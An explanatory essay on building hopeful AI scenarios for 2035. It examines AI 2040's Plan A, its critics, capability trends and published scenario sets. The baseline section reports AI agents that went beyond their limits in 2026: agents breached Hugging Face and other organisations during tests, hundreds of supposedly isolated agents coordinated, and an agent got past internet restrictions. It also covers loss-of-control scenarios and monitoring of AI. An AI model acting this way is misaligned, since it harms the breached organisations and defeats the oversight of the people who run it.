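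The third assumed event isn't due until 2035. A saving of 100 to 1,000 times over ten years means that the computing needed falls by 37% to 50% a year, which isn't outlandish by recent standards. But many researchers would count an AI system that keeps learning as a fundamental leap towards general intelligence, so this assumption fits poorly with the first. *AI in 2035* says that training with less computing breaks up monopolies, but leaves out a danger. Alexander, introducing a different scenario, warns that once people can train a dangerous system on a university laboratory's hardware, governments can no longer check that nobody is doing it. In that scenario, this could destroy an international agreement.

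### The rule behind AI 2040: Plan A

That scenario is *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026. Thomas Larsen led the work, and his co-authors were Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project. They call it "a recommendation, not a prediction". It is 90 pages long, with more than a dozen supplements, and they keep revising it. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide on a Japanese consulting firm's website, gives many of the scenario's figures as they stood on 4 October 2026.

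On its default path, American companies race to automate AI research with very little government control. AI systems take over the programming in early 2030, and superintelligence follows about a year later.

The scenario makes one large favourable assumption, which is that the US government is wise "by narrative fiat", in Alexander's words. Everyone else follows their own incentives and tries to thwart America when that benefits them. This rule is useful because it prevents the scenario from reaching a good outcome by simply making China generous. The scenario has to include terms that China would accept for its own reasons.

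In the story, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little, and AI dominates the 2028 election. By then the government has had several scares like the one in 2026 over Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. In 2029 the president proposes that the United States and China slow down together, and China agrees. Like the Americans, China's leaders worry about lost jobs, unrest and AI systems that nobody controls. They are also behind, so an enforced tie would suit them, and they fear what the United States might do to them if it reached superintelligence first.

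Neither government trusts the other, so the deal relies on inspection. It regulates chips because only a few factories can make the advanced ones, and the data centres that hold them are too large and use too much power to hide easily. Big data-centre owners and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other. By the end of 2029, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of the computing power used for AI. Until then, all new training stops, though companies can keep serving customers with the models they have. Most other countries then join.

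This first version of the deal is crude, which makes the story easier to believe. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how the scenario's governments hurriedly put together a stopgap and build a sturdier system from it.

Research restarts in 2030 under four principles. Governments slow progress whenever they need time to be confident that it is safe. Companies publish almost everything about how they train their models but keep customers' conversations private. Firms in many countries catch up with the leaders, so no small group controls the best AI. Finally, progress should be reversible. A government can switch off a data centre, but nobody can take back an algorithm once it has spread, so companies improve their systems mainly by using more compute instead of better algorithms.

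Tom Davidson, a researcher who commented on the scenario, calls the extra compute "dry tinder", because companies could use it for a much faster race if the deal collapsed. The scenario addresses this danger with "mutually assured compute destruction". China builds new data centres in Canada and America builds them in Mongolia, where each country's machines are exposed to the other's military. If the deal fails, each side would destroy its own machines before the rival could seize them.

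In 2035 AI systems match the best human experts in every field, and governments pause further increases in capability. Companies keep the systems in guarded data centres, where people and other AI systems monitor their work. Researchers use the pause to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. In 2040 governments begin to give some of their powers to AI systems they have come to trust, and a careful move to superintelligence follows.

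According to Alexander, the authors don't wait longer partly because agreements between rivals tend to fail eventually. The nuclear arms treaties START and New START lasted for decades, but Russia suspended New START in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years. A secret project using hidden chips might also catch up after a decade or more, and cheaper training would gradually make such projects easier. So the authors aim for the fastest pace they consider safe.

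### The world it depicts around 2035

By 2035 AI systems and robots do about 85% of all work, measured by its economic value, up from about 20% in 2032. Real output grows by about 50% in 2032, and faster after that, until governments limit growth to one doubling a year. Without a limit, a small difference in growth could upset the balance between America and China. In Alexander's example, if America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would grow about ninefold in ten years. The fastest growth happens in special economic zones that all the parties monitor.

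In the scenario, most Americans no longer have jobs. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a long interview with Kokotajlo, report that only 8% of Americans are in paid work by 2036–37. In the version that Hamamoto read in October, the employment rate falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038. People live on a "citizen's dividend", which the government funds from companies' fees for permits to run compute and robots. Robots build new apartment buildings, most goods are very cheap, and medicine has cured several diseases.

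Kokotajlo is less sure about social life. He expects today's political factions to disappear and new ones to form around ideas that AI systems have helped discover. People would still think at their ordinary speed, which would slow social change, but with AI assistants they would probably find the period bewildering.

The scenario needs voters to approve much of this, and it explains their approval partly by having trustworthy AI forecasters advise the public and politicians on which policies will work. Alexander calls this the "excuse" for the political will in the story. Voters' anxiety about their jobs is a simpler motive, and it already exists. In April 2026, Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) described a congressional candidate's response to it, a proposal for direct payments to Americans, worker training and government oversight of AI. Political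 groups funded by the AI industry were spending heavily against him, so a scenario that includes a dividend should also explain how its supporters win.

### Checking the dividend

At launch, the dividend was $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. That is a 64-fold rise in two years, but an economy that can double only once a year grows at most fourfold in that time.

The project has an explanation for this apparent mistake. Automation makes most goods so cheap that dollars become a poor guide to what people can buy, so the government pegs the dividend to compute. The payment then rises with compute production, while the limit on growth applies to the whole economy. The dividend can also rise faster than output if its share of output grows.

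So the two figures don't contradict each other, but the dividend may still be too large. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so $1.6 million for each would total about $430 trillion. If US output reached $36 trillion in 2031, about what ordinary growth would produce, then rose by 50% in 2032 and doubled every year after that, it would also be about $430 trillion in 2035, and the dividend would take all of it. The comparison is rough, since the scenario may have faster growth before 2032 and its adjusted dollars may not match an ordinary measure of output.

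The revised figures are much easier to defend. The dividend now starts at $45,000 in 2032 and reaches about $1 million in 2035, in 2025 dollars. On the same assumptions, it would take about 23% of US output in 2032 and 63% in 2035. If machines do 20% of the work in 2032 and 85% in 2035, permit fees could hardly cover the dividend in 2032 but could cover it by 2035.

In a comment under the launch announcement, a reader pointed out another slip, a footnote in which the world economy grows by "200x orders of magnitude" in the 2030s. The intended figure was presumably 200 times, which takes between seven and eight doublings and stays within the limit.

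Many economists would reject the growth rates altogether. Hamamoto cites James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who thinks 50% growth in one year belongs to "science fantasy" and that even 50% over five years would be extraordinary for a rich country. Windfall Trust notes that critics also dispute how much automated research would speed up progress and how quickly AI would spread through the economy. *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post from the project, acknowledges large uncertainties about the economics and notes that mainstream economists expect growth to continue at about 3% a year. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also finds the projections too optimistic, but he argues that the plan would survive much slower growth. The case for inspecting data centres doesn't depend on a million-dollar dividend,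 but the dividend helps make the slowdown attractive to voters.

### The authors' odds

Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors gave Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. By October, estimates from five of them ranged from 3% to 15%, according to Hamamoto. All five thought a race was the most likely path. The table shows their odds for each plan and Lifland's estimate of the chance of a great future if the United States attempts that plan from early 2029.

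| Plan | What happens | Odds that it happens | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree a verified slowdown | 3–15% | 42% |
| B | The US sabotages Chinese AI projects and spends the time it gains on safety | 8–15% | 25% |
| C+ | The US slows its own companies through regulation | 8–25% | 25% |
| C | The leading company gives up part of its lead for safety | 10–20% | 20% |
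| D | Companies race and spend little on safety | 25–50% | 10% |

The authors also describe Plan S, in which governments halt frontier AI development indefinitely. They think it might be better than Plan A but expect such a deal to collapse within about ten years, setting off another race.

Lifland warns that his estimates are rough guesses. If they are right, the chance that Plan A happens and leads to a great future is between about 1% and 6%. That outcome is unlikely, but it can still be worth working towards, because moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would add about a third of a percentage point to the chance of a great future.

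Even Plan A is dangerous. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% if it goes ahead, and compares it to "playing Russian roulette with everyone", but he prefers it because he thinks the alternatives are worse. The scenario also assumes that the deal survives. Replying to a reader under a copy of Zvi's post, a member of the team put the chance that the deal collapses or badly weakens before 2040 at about 50%, and the chance that a secret project reaches expert-level AI undetected by then at about 10%.

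Alignment also has to be moderately difficult. If it were easy, nobody would need the slowdown, and if it were very hard, researchers wouldn't solve it before the deal broke down. No president can choose how hard alignment is, so the scenario partly accounts for this by including branches in which China cheats or regulators approve a flawed safety case. The pause can also continue if alignment remains unsolved.

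Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, first thought the plan needed too many unlikely things to go right. He then decided that the problem was hard and that this was the best plan available. Both reactions are reasonable, because the best available plan can still be very likely to fail.

### *Selective Optimism* and the replies

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher and paid part-time consultant to the project, wrote the most detailed criticism, *Selective Optimism*, to accompany the launch. The project asked for the essay but didn't review it.

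Ngo calls the scenario an "optimistic forecast" and argues that readers can't tell which parts its authors want. Humanity's handover of control to AI systems in 2040, for example, could be the best outcome the authors can imagine, the most realistic of the good ones or the easiest to persuade people to accept. Ngo wants a far slower handover. In the scenario, researchers turn alignment into a science in 2038 and governments begin handing over power two years later, which leaves ordinary people little time to understand the change or consent to it. He also doubts that anybody wants "five centuries in five years" of scientific progress. If even a safety group appears to recommend that pace, politicians may conclude that nothing slower is feasible.

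Larsen replied by pointing to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. According to Zvi, the authors would also prefer a slower handover. Alexander adds that the scenario has superintelligence follow soon after 2040 only for "narrative flow", and that if the trusted AI systems needed until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time.

These replies answer Ngo's question, but most readers will never see them. Zvi predicts that most people who discuss Plan A won't read it, and will reduce it to a few sentences about slowing down and making a deal with China. The labels therefore need to be in the main text, next to the events. For Plan A they could look like this, with labels inferred partly from what the authors and Alexander have written:

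| Element | Who must act, and why they might | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The US proposes a verified slowdown | A new president, after an election about AI | Wanted |
| Americans get a $45,000 dividend in 2032, while people abroad average $1,200 | American politicians, who answer to American voters | Included for realism |
| Canada hosts Chinese data centres | The Canadian government, for the income | Included for realism |
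| Superintelligence arrives soon after the 2040 handover | Regulators and trusted AI systems, which could wait | Neutral |

The authors call the low payments abroad "a concession to political reality". The Canadian entry shows why the column of motives is useful. Kyle Corbitt, one of the critics Zvi quotes, can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if they are put in Canada because America could easily attack them there. Zvi thinks voters might accept them for enough money. Either way, under the authors' rule, only the United States is assumed to be unusually wise, so Canada needs a believable reason to agree.

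Ngo also suggested removing every date after the deal, because progress would depend on research and votes that nobody can predict. Zvi disagrees, and expects critics would then have complained about the missing dates. An author could keep the dates and mark those that depend on an earlier success, for example by writing "two years after regulators first approve a safety case".

Ngo also objects that the scenario underrates domestic politics. He expects AI to cause serious conflict inside both countries long before superintelligence. Republicans fear censorship by technology companies, Democrats fear the power of those companies' owners, and China's leaders fear losing control of their population. These worries could make both governments cautious without a race to force them into a deal. Ngo adds that describing the situation as a race may help cause one, and that an agreement would be sturdier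 if it grew out of regulation each country already had.

Larsen answered that people in Washington already think in terms of a race, so a scenario that ignored this would seem unrealistic. But the project has since moved towards Ngo's position. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects that slowing American research would slow China too, because Chinese companies build heavily on American advances. In August 2026 the project published tentative proposals for domestic rules.

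China's motives are also in dispute. One critic Zvi discusses thinks Beijing might accept equality in AI but would refuse a deal that made American superiority permanent. In the scenario, the United States gets 35% of the world's compute and robots, China gets 20% and other countries share the rest. Both sides can use equally capable systems, but America can run many more of them. Calling this "an enforced tie" therefore understates the American advantage, and the scenario needs a stronger explanation of why China would sign.

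Ngo's last objection is that the authors accept too readily that AI will, by default, suddenly become far more powerful. AI systems have done much better on tests than most people expected ten years ago, but they have changed the world much less than those scores would have suggested. He compares them to psychologists, many of them brilliant, whose work over recent decades hasn't added up to steady progress in understanding the mind. He still expects rapid change by historical standards, and thinks that in 10 to 20 years control of AI will matter about as much as control of the American or Chinese military does today.

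Kokotajlo rejected the charge that he had been uncritical, pointing out that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted and that their use of AI to speed up their own research already has an important effect on the world. His evidence shows that companies find AI valuable, but not that faster research will soon produce superintelligence, which is the point in dispute. If Ngo is right, the default path is slower, and the list of departures from it changes. A president in 2029 would have less reason to propose an emergency deal, and ordinary regulation would have more time to work.

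The scenario also assumes that many AI systems of similar strength will coexist. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* considers this about 70% likely, but says the scenario should have flagged the assumption as controversial.

### Who would own the companies

In Plan A, private companies still train and sell the most advanced AI, under close supervision. A commenter on the launch announcement thinks these companies would not stay private. The commenter argues that the US government would make a deal with China only if it believed superintelligence was near and dangerous enough to justify one, and that a government that believed this would not leave the technology in private hands.

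He also gives politicians a motive. Many Americans dislike AI companies, and in an election about AI the candidate with the simplest answer would have an advantage. "Take them over" is simpler than a system of inspections and permits. He thinks the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, would provide the legal authority. He adds that the country has done more drastic things, such as banning alcohol.

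Plan B includes something close to a takeover, in which the president controls a single project that merges the major American AI companies. Plan A avoids this, evidently because it would concentrate power in one person and because the plan depends on many companies competing in public view.

The reader's argument is too strict, because governments often leave dangerous technology in private hands and regulate it heavily. Private companies own most American nuclear power stations, for example. Plan A would also make ownership less valuable, since companies would have to publish their research and wait for permission to build stronger systems. These are reasons a government could leave the companies private, but he is right that an angry electorate might not let it. Continued private ownership should be on the list of departures as a desired outcome, with the president and Congress named as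 those who would have to resist a popular alternative.

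## Fixing the starting point and the kind of AI that exists in 2035

The default path and the list of departures both start from the present, so an author has to describe the present before she invents anything. The description needs a date because AI changes so quickly. She then has to choose how capable AI will be in 2035, because she can't determine it from today's measurements.

### A baseline for October 2026

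A useful baseline fits on a page or two. Each entry gives a fact, its date, who measured or reported it, and what remains in doubt. An AI scenario needs entries on what the best systems can do, where they have escaped control and how their developers responded.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's capability by its "time horizon". This is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. GO-Science cites METR figures of about 4 minutes for March 2024 and 12 hours for February 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March.

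METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so nobody knows how far the best models exceed that figure. GO-Science also warns that the tasks come from software engineering and that a 50% success rate is only partial reliability. A 16-hour result therefore doesn't show that a model could do two days of a nurse's work unsupervised.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026). METR investigated separately and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April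 (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). These breaches all happened during tests, so they are poor evidence of how often agents in ordinary commercial use break into systems.

Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced a much broader pause in training, testing and running its most capable models with tools.

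News reports give different reasons for that last pause. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes it to an agent in training that got past internet restrictions on 20 September. The Associated Press tied it to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. A baseline should record both accounts and note that OpenAI gave no end date, so an author who publishes in December has to check whether the pause is over.

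Given these entries, a hopeful scenario can't begin with companies that reliably contain their agents. But it can cite the pauses as evidence that developers will stop for weeks when something alarms them. That makes a longer pause a smaller departure from the default path than it was in 2025, though the companies paused voluntarily and could resume when they chose.

### Why the trend cannot settle 2035

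In METR's data since 2019, the time horizon has doubled about every seven months. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts it at 89 days for the period since 2024. The table extends each rate from a 16-hour time horizon in March 2026 to the end of 2035, counting 2,000 hours as a work-year. The last two rows change the pace slightly along the way.

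| Time the horizon takes to double | Doublings by the end of 2035 | Implied task length |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 16.7 | About 860 work-years |
| Four months | 29.3 | About 5 million work-years |
| 89 days | 40 | About 9 billion work-years |
| Four months, then 20% longer each time | 10.6 | About 12 work-years |
| Four months, then 10% shorter each time | No limit | Infinite by July 2029 |

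A task of 860 work-years would occupy a hundred people for almost nine years. The 89-day row implies a task that would occupy every worker in the world for about two and a half years, and it is hard to say what such a task would be.

Measurements over the next year may not show which row is right. By March 2027 the horizon would be about 96 hours in the slowing case and 167 hours in the accelerating one, and METR's present tasks can't reliably measure either. The past rate is uncertain too. GO-Science's two figures imply a doubling about every three months, but the doubling time is about four and a half months when measured from GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and has a horizon of 3.5 minutes in METR's table.

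Growth in the computing power that has driven much of AI's progress will probably slow. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, expects shortages of electricity, chips and data, along with communication delays inside huge data centres, to slow the growth of the largest training runs. Even its fastest scenario includes such a slowdown. Better algorithms could make up for it, so AI progress itself may not slow.

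Forecasters disagree about as widely as the table suggests. Metaculus asks when developers will announce the first "weakly general" AI system and the first general one. At one point the median answers were September 2027 and November 2030. In late July 2026 they were August 2028 and October 2032. An author who quotes either median should include the date she read it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports much later dates. The median expert expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts) expects it in 2047. Both forecasts assume that AGI arrives before 2100.

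Part of the gap comes from definitions. The institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is far more demanding than Metaculus's "weakly general" system. But people also disagree about the pace of progress, and the institute thinks recent test results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates that pace. Because 2035 falls well inside the range of forecasts, an author can't avoid the disagreement by picking one from the middle. It is better to choose one possible future, describe the AI in it, and tell readers that the choice is an assumption.

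### Combining the uncertainties

The simplest method uses two uncertainties with two states each, which gives four scenarios. *The future of AI in the world of work* (2024), from the EESC, an EU advisory body, builds its 2035 scenarios on geopolitical tensions and public acceptance of AI. A reader can remember all four, but neither uncertainty is about what AI can do.

Morphological analysis handles more uncertainties at once. The author lists them, gives each a few possible states, rules out pairs of states that can't occur together, and chooses from the remaining combinations. The six uncertainties in the table come from GO-Science's 2026 set. The three states for each are illustrative, and only those in the first row are GO-Science's own.

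| Uncertainty | Low state | Middle state | High state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | AI matches most people at most of them | AI outperforms experts at nearly all of them |
| Access to models | A few companies control every strong model | Free models are about a year behind | Anyone can download a model as good as the best |
| Security | Developers lose control of some systems | Serious incidents happen, but people contain them | Serious incidents are rare |
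| Adoption | Few organisations rely on AI | Some industries do | Nearly all do |
| Job losses | Few | Heavy in some trades | Heavy across office work |
| Global cooperation | Open rivalry | Shared safety standards | Inspected limits on the strongest models |

Six uncertainties with three states each give 729 combinations (3^6), which is too many to judge one by one. There are only 135 pairs of states from different uncertainties to check, and each incompatible pair eliminates the 81 combinations that contain it.

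AI can't cause heavy job losses across office work if it outperforms people at only a minority of tasks, or if few organisations rely on it. Governments can't enforce limits on the strongest models if anyone can download one as good. Each of these three judgements removes 81 combinations, but together they remove 201 rather than 243 because some combinations contain more than one incompatible pair.

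The 2026 baseline is a reason to keep the combination of low capability and loss of control, which an author might also want to rule out on the theory that only very advanced AI escapes. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before anyone had shown that AI could match most people at most cognitive tasks.

This leaves 528 combinations, still far too many to write, so the author has to choose for relevance as well as consistency. She also shouldn't treat the count as a measure of probability, since appearing in 300 of the 528 combinations doesn't make a future more likely.

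A newer technique, cross-impact balance analysis, lets each state make others more or less likely instead of only allowing or forbidding them. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) uses an AI model to simulate experts who agree on the states and their interactions. The analysis then generates consistent pathways and subjects them to random shocks. The method is cheap, but simulated experts from the same model may share blind spots, so an author should at least have real specialists check the interactions.

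### How the Centre for Future Generations did it

The Centre for Future Generations used morphological analysis to build the scenarios by Özcan and colleagues. The team began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI, then kept nine that were as independent as possible. The team dropped public backlash because backlash acts mainly through other factors, such as the chance of an international agreement, and dropped job losses because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes.

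Each of the nine factors became a yes-or-no question with a precise threshold. For example, an international safety agreement counts only if at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, adopt binding restrictions on powerful models. Automated AI research counts if agents could make the whole research process at least three times faster, even if nobody uses them that way.

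Nine yes-or-no questions give 512 combinations. The team judged small groups of factors first and published four examples of what it discarded:

- an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, since governments would have less reason to race
- unsolved alignment without automated research, since weaker AI would make the problem less urgent
- a developer at least a year ahead of everyone, an American lead over China of less than a year, and no international agreement
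- powerful models that anyone can download, without large-scale misuse

By themselves these rules would leave 210 combinations. The team then grouped similar stories into about ten.

Some of the rules are worth rechecking. The team treated it as impossible to have both a clear front-runner and an American lead over China of less than a year, but that holds only if the front-runner is American. If a Chinese company were two years ahead of everyone else, both conditions would be met.

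The rule about free models matters more to an optimist. The team excluded scenarios in which powerful free models exist without large-scale misuse. The team said it did this because misuse is more useful for policymakers to study, not because the combination is unlikely. Many supporters of d/acc hope for this future, so an author who borrows a set of scenarios should find out why its makers left others out.

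About twenty outside experts commented on the drafts between late 2024 and April 2025. Their advice led the team to add an ending to its arms race in which the rivalry lasts for years without a war. These are the scenarios in the published set, Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*:

- In "Plateau", progress stalls, and cheap, specialised AI either spreads safely or fuels a wave of cyberattacks.
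- In "Big AI", a few companies sell capable agents that still need human oversight. They either drive growth or become too powerful for governments to challenge.
- In "Diplomacy", a serious AI incident slows development, followed by either careful licensing or a pause that doesn't hold.
- In "Arms Race", the United States and China end up in a hot war or a long standoff.
- In "Take-off", AI rapidly improves itself, and people either lose control of it or live with many competing developers.

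Comparing a branch with the baseline shows whether the branch is out of date. In "Plateau," software teams routinely use coding agents by mid-2026, which is correct, but progress flattens by the end of that year as data and investment run short. METR's results make a stall that early hard to believe. The branch could still be useful if the stall were moved to 2029 and its cause explained.

### The British set

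GO-Science developed its first set of scenarios in 2023 from five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. Analysts tested each outcome against every other and kept 13 combinations, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. For the 2026 set, GO-Science separated job losses from adoption, because how widely people use AI is a different question from how it affects employment. The Centre for Future Generations left job losses out because they follow from other factors. An author who includes shared income in the definition of success will probably find GO-Science's choice more useful.

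The new scenarios follow three paths for AI capability up to 2030. If progress slows, AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. It then causes little disruption in "Slow Burn", but in "Open Frontier" people adopt it widely, many lose their jobs, and defences fail to contain many of the harms.

If progress continues, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In "Augmented Growth", the economy booms, many new kinds of job appear, and people still supervise most work. In "Transformation Economy", people are no longer involved in most of that work, and profits go largely to companies abroad. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, and companies racing each other neglect safety.

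"Augmented Growth" is the most natural starting point for a hopeful scenario. International standards keep most of its AI systems secure, and labour markets adapt. But a writer who starts there has to add the five years after 2030 and explain who wrote the standards and why companies followed them.

Neither organisation estimated how likely its scenarios are. The Centre for Future Generations considered doing so but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take every future seriously. Leaving out the odds makes sense when officials are testing a policy against several futures. Readers of a single scenario have nothing to compare it with, so the author should give rough odds for the branch. Tomorrow's AI is a convenient source of neighbouring futures.

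A statement of the branch can be very short, for example: "In 2035 AI matches most professionals at most office work. Companies can run agents only for approved purposes, and at least four companies in three countries sell models of similar strength. I give this about a 15% chance." A reader who thinks superintelligence will arrive in 2031 can see immediately where she disagrees and still judge whether the rest of the story follows.

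### AI Pathways

AI Pathways started from two possible paths, tool AI and d/acc. The Foresight Institute chose them because people often mention them but rarely describe them in detail. In August 2025 it published a scenario for each, with a timeline, necessary conditions and drawbacks. Petrini and Erkers developed the scenarios through expert interviews and several rounds of comments on their drafts.

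The institute lists thirteen contributors for each scenario and says they do not necessarily endorse the result. The Tool AI contributors include the economist Anton Korinek, researchers at Anthropic, Google and DeepMind, and Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute. The d/acc contributors include the economist Glen Weyl, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum Vitalik Buterin, and people who work on vaccines, privacy and open-source machinery.

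The Tool AI scenario explores whether people can get many of the benefits they expect from AGI without building it. Machines still take over much production, so national and regional funds own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories. These funds pay dividends to citizens, but poverty remains a problem.

One reader of the announcement liked the funds because people who lose their wages could still have income and influence from what they own. He also expected automation of office work to raise demand for physical jobs and lift most people out of poverty, at least until robots take those jobs too. That may be too hopeful, because former office workers would compete for the same physical jobs, which could hold wages down.

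The d/acc scenario spreads production and decision-making across many communities. Solar panels and batteries form local grids that earn money by trading electricity and can disconnect from the main grid when it fails. AI software shifts demand between the grid, shared batteries and electric cars. Container farms and seed co-operatives supplement large-scale agriculture. Scientists divide their careers between universities, open-source projects, companies and prediction markets, where people bet on whether results will hold up.

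The scenario includes a serious drawback. Rich communities can afford several days of backup power, while poorer ones stay exposed to blackouts. Details like this make the scenario read less like an advertisement.

The reader objected that batteries are too expensive to store several days of power. This is because the extra capacity would rarely be used. A battery charged and discharged every day completes 3,650 cycles in ten years. Capacity added for three-day blackouts that happen twice a year is used only 20 times in that period, so each unit of electricity from it costs about 180 times as much. Trading power can pay for the first few hours of storage but is unlikely to pay for the third day. The reader suggested compressed air and pumped water as cheaper options at large scale, as well as cars that feed power back into the grid. He thought very small nuclear reactors might suit isolated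 places that ship in diesel, such as parts of Alaska, but would struggle to compete elsewhere.

A rough calculation supports his doubts about container farms too. A person needs about 2.3 kWh of food energy a day. If lamps turn half their electricity into light and a crop turns 3% of that light into something people can eat, feeding one person takes about 150 kWh a day, roughly five times what an average American home uses. Container farms can supply lettuce, but not the "baseline of food security" that they provide in the scenario. Local grain stores would provide it better and fit the rest of the story.

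He also thought most scientists would rather specialise than divide their careers. Judging by the affiliations the institute lists, none of the thirteen d/acc contributors worked for a power company or a commercial farm, which may be why these details remained after several rounds of comments. An author can avoid the problem by finding one specialist for each technology her story depends on.

### Is the Tool AI branch still open?

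When AI Pathways came out, agents were not yet common, and a writer could still imagine companies choosing tools instead. By late 2026 agents are common, and GO-Science expects commercial and national-security pressure to drive rapid adoption in most futures. A writer can no longer plausibly describe a 2035 in which nobody has built capable agents, but could still describe one in which people restrict them.

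Research often compares extremes. RAND modelled the economics of a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, and an "Agent World", where AI does tasks at least as well as people and can copy itself. The world of 2026 is between the two, because companies have capable agents but still supervise them, often badly. A writer who chooses the Tool World therefore has to show people taking some autonomy away from systems that already have it.

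AI Pathways reports that nearly every expert interviewed for the project preferred a Tool AI future, "at least for the near term". But the project selected this small group, so their preference is weak evidence of what experts in general think. The reader who commented on both scenarios had run surveys and found little support for banning agents. On the Effective Altruism Forum, only one of 39 people voted for a ban. He had asked about a permanent ban, though, and thought a temporary one might get more support.

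The project team replied that the people it had talked to saw Tool AI as "mostly interim" and wanted to keep their options open by using tools first and building AGI later, once institutions were better prepared. This is the strongest case for the branch, because a society can still build AGI after waiting, but it may not be able to undo the damage from building it too early. Waiting also has downsides, especially for people who would benefit from faster medical research.

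In *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a 2026 Future of Life Institute podcast episode, Aguirre still supported purpose-built tools under human control. He proposed liability for harm, limits on access, outside safeguards and international cooperation. A simple calculation shows how liability could make companies prefer tools, and why the effect might not last.

Suppose a company spends $5 to have an agent process an invoice, and $10 more to have a person check the work. Once in 1,000 invoices, the agent pays a fraudster and somebody loses $20,000, an average of $20 per invoice. If the loss falls on somebody else, the company will skip the check and pay $5 instead of $15. If the law makes the company pay for the loss, an unchecked invoice costs it $25 on average, and checking is cheaper as long as it catches more than half of the errors.

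Suppose a better model makes the error only once in 10,000 invoices. The unchecked agent costs $7 even with full liability, so the company has no financial reason to keep a person involved. Liability therefore favours tools only while agents are unreliable. To keep people in control once agents become reliable, the scenario needs a law requiring a human decision even when it costs more, and voters who continue to support it.

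Petrini and Erkers wrote the two futures separately, but an author can combine them. Erkers discussed ways to do this in the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI* (2025). For example, a scenario could follow Tool AI on how much an AI system may do without approval and d/acc on who runs it. A regional hospital group might own a model that reads scans, with a doctor approving every diagnosis and open-source security tools protecting the model from attack.

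An author who treats Tool AI as an interim stage also has to decide what ends it. Otherwise she can end it whenever it suits the plot. For example, regulators could stop requiring people to check invoices once independent tests have found fewer than one serious error in 10,000 for two years running, but keep the requirement for weapons, court rulings and the training of new AI models until at least 2035.

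## Building on projects that already exist

After choosing how capable AI will be, an author needs people and organisations to put it to good use. Readers will more easily believe in ones that already exist. She can expand an existing office by explaining only why it grew, whereas for a new world agency that appears in 2031 she has to explain who agreed to it, who pays for it and why it has any power.

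### How researchers collected seeds

Building scenarios from seeds comes from environmental research. In *Bright spots* (2016), Bennett, Solan and colleagues thought that most scenarios of the planet's future described collapse, a vague utopia or a slightly improved present. They wanted better material for a "good Anthropocene". The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the age in which people shape the whole planet's natural systems. Each seed had to exist, at least as a prototype, but not yet be dominant.

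The team sent a form to networks of sustainability researchers and practitioners. Contributors described the problem each project addressed, who ran it, how many people took part, how it brought about change and what helped or limited its spread. The team kept all of the first 100 entries and sorted them with cluster analysis, which groups entries that have similar attributes. This gave six types:

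- farming that works with nature, such as Japanese rice terraces that city volunteers help to maintain
- greener cities, such as New York's High Line, a park on an abandoned railway
- new knowledge and education, such as a South African programme that trains graduates in biodiversity
- new relations between a city and its surroundings, such as an Indian experiment in which local people stopped silt from filling Chandigarh's lake
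- fairer decision-making, such as structured dialogues between opposing groups
- social movements, such as the campaign to sell investments in fossil fuels

The team kept every entry, so contributors didn't have to prove that their projects worked. The Ecological Society of America's *Envisioning a good Anthropocene* describes one seed that offers health care in exchange for a commitment to cut down fewer trees. The project's organisers reported 68% less illegal logging over five years. Logging might have fallen anyway, so an author would want a comparison with similar forests where nobody made the offer.

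### From seeds to a future world

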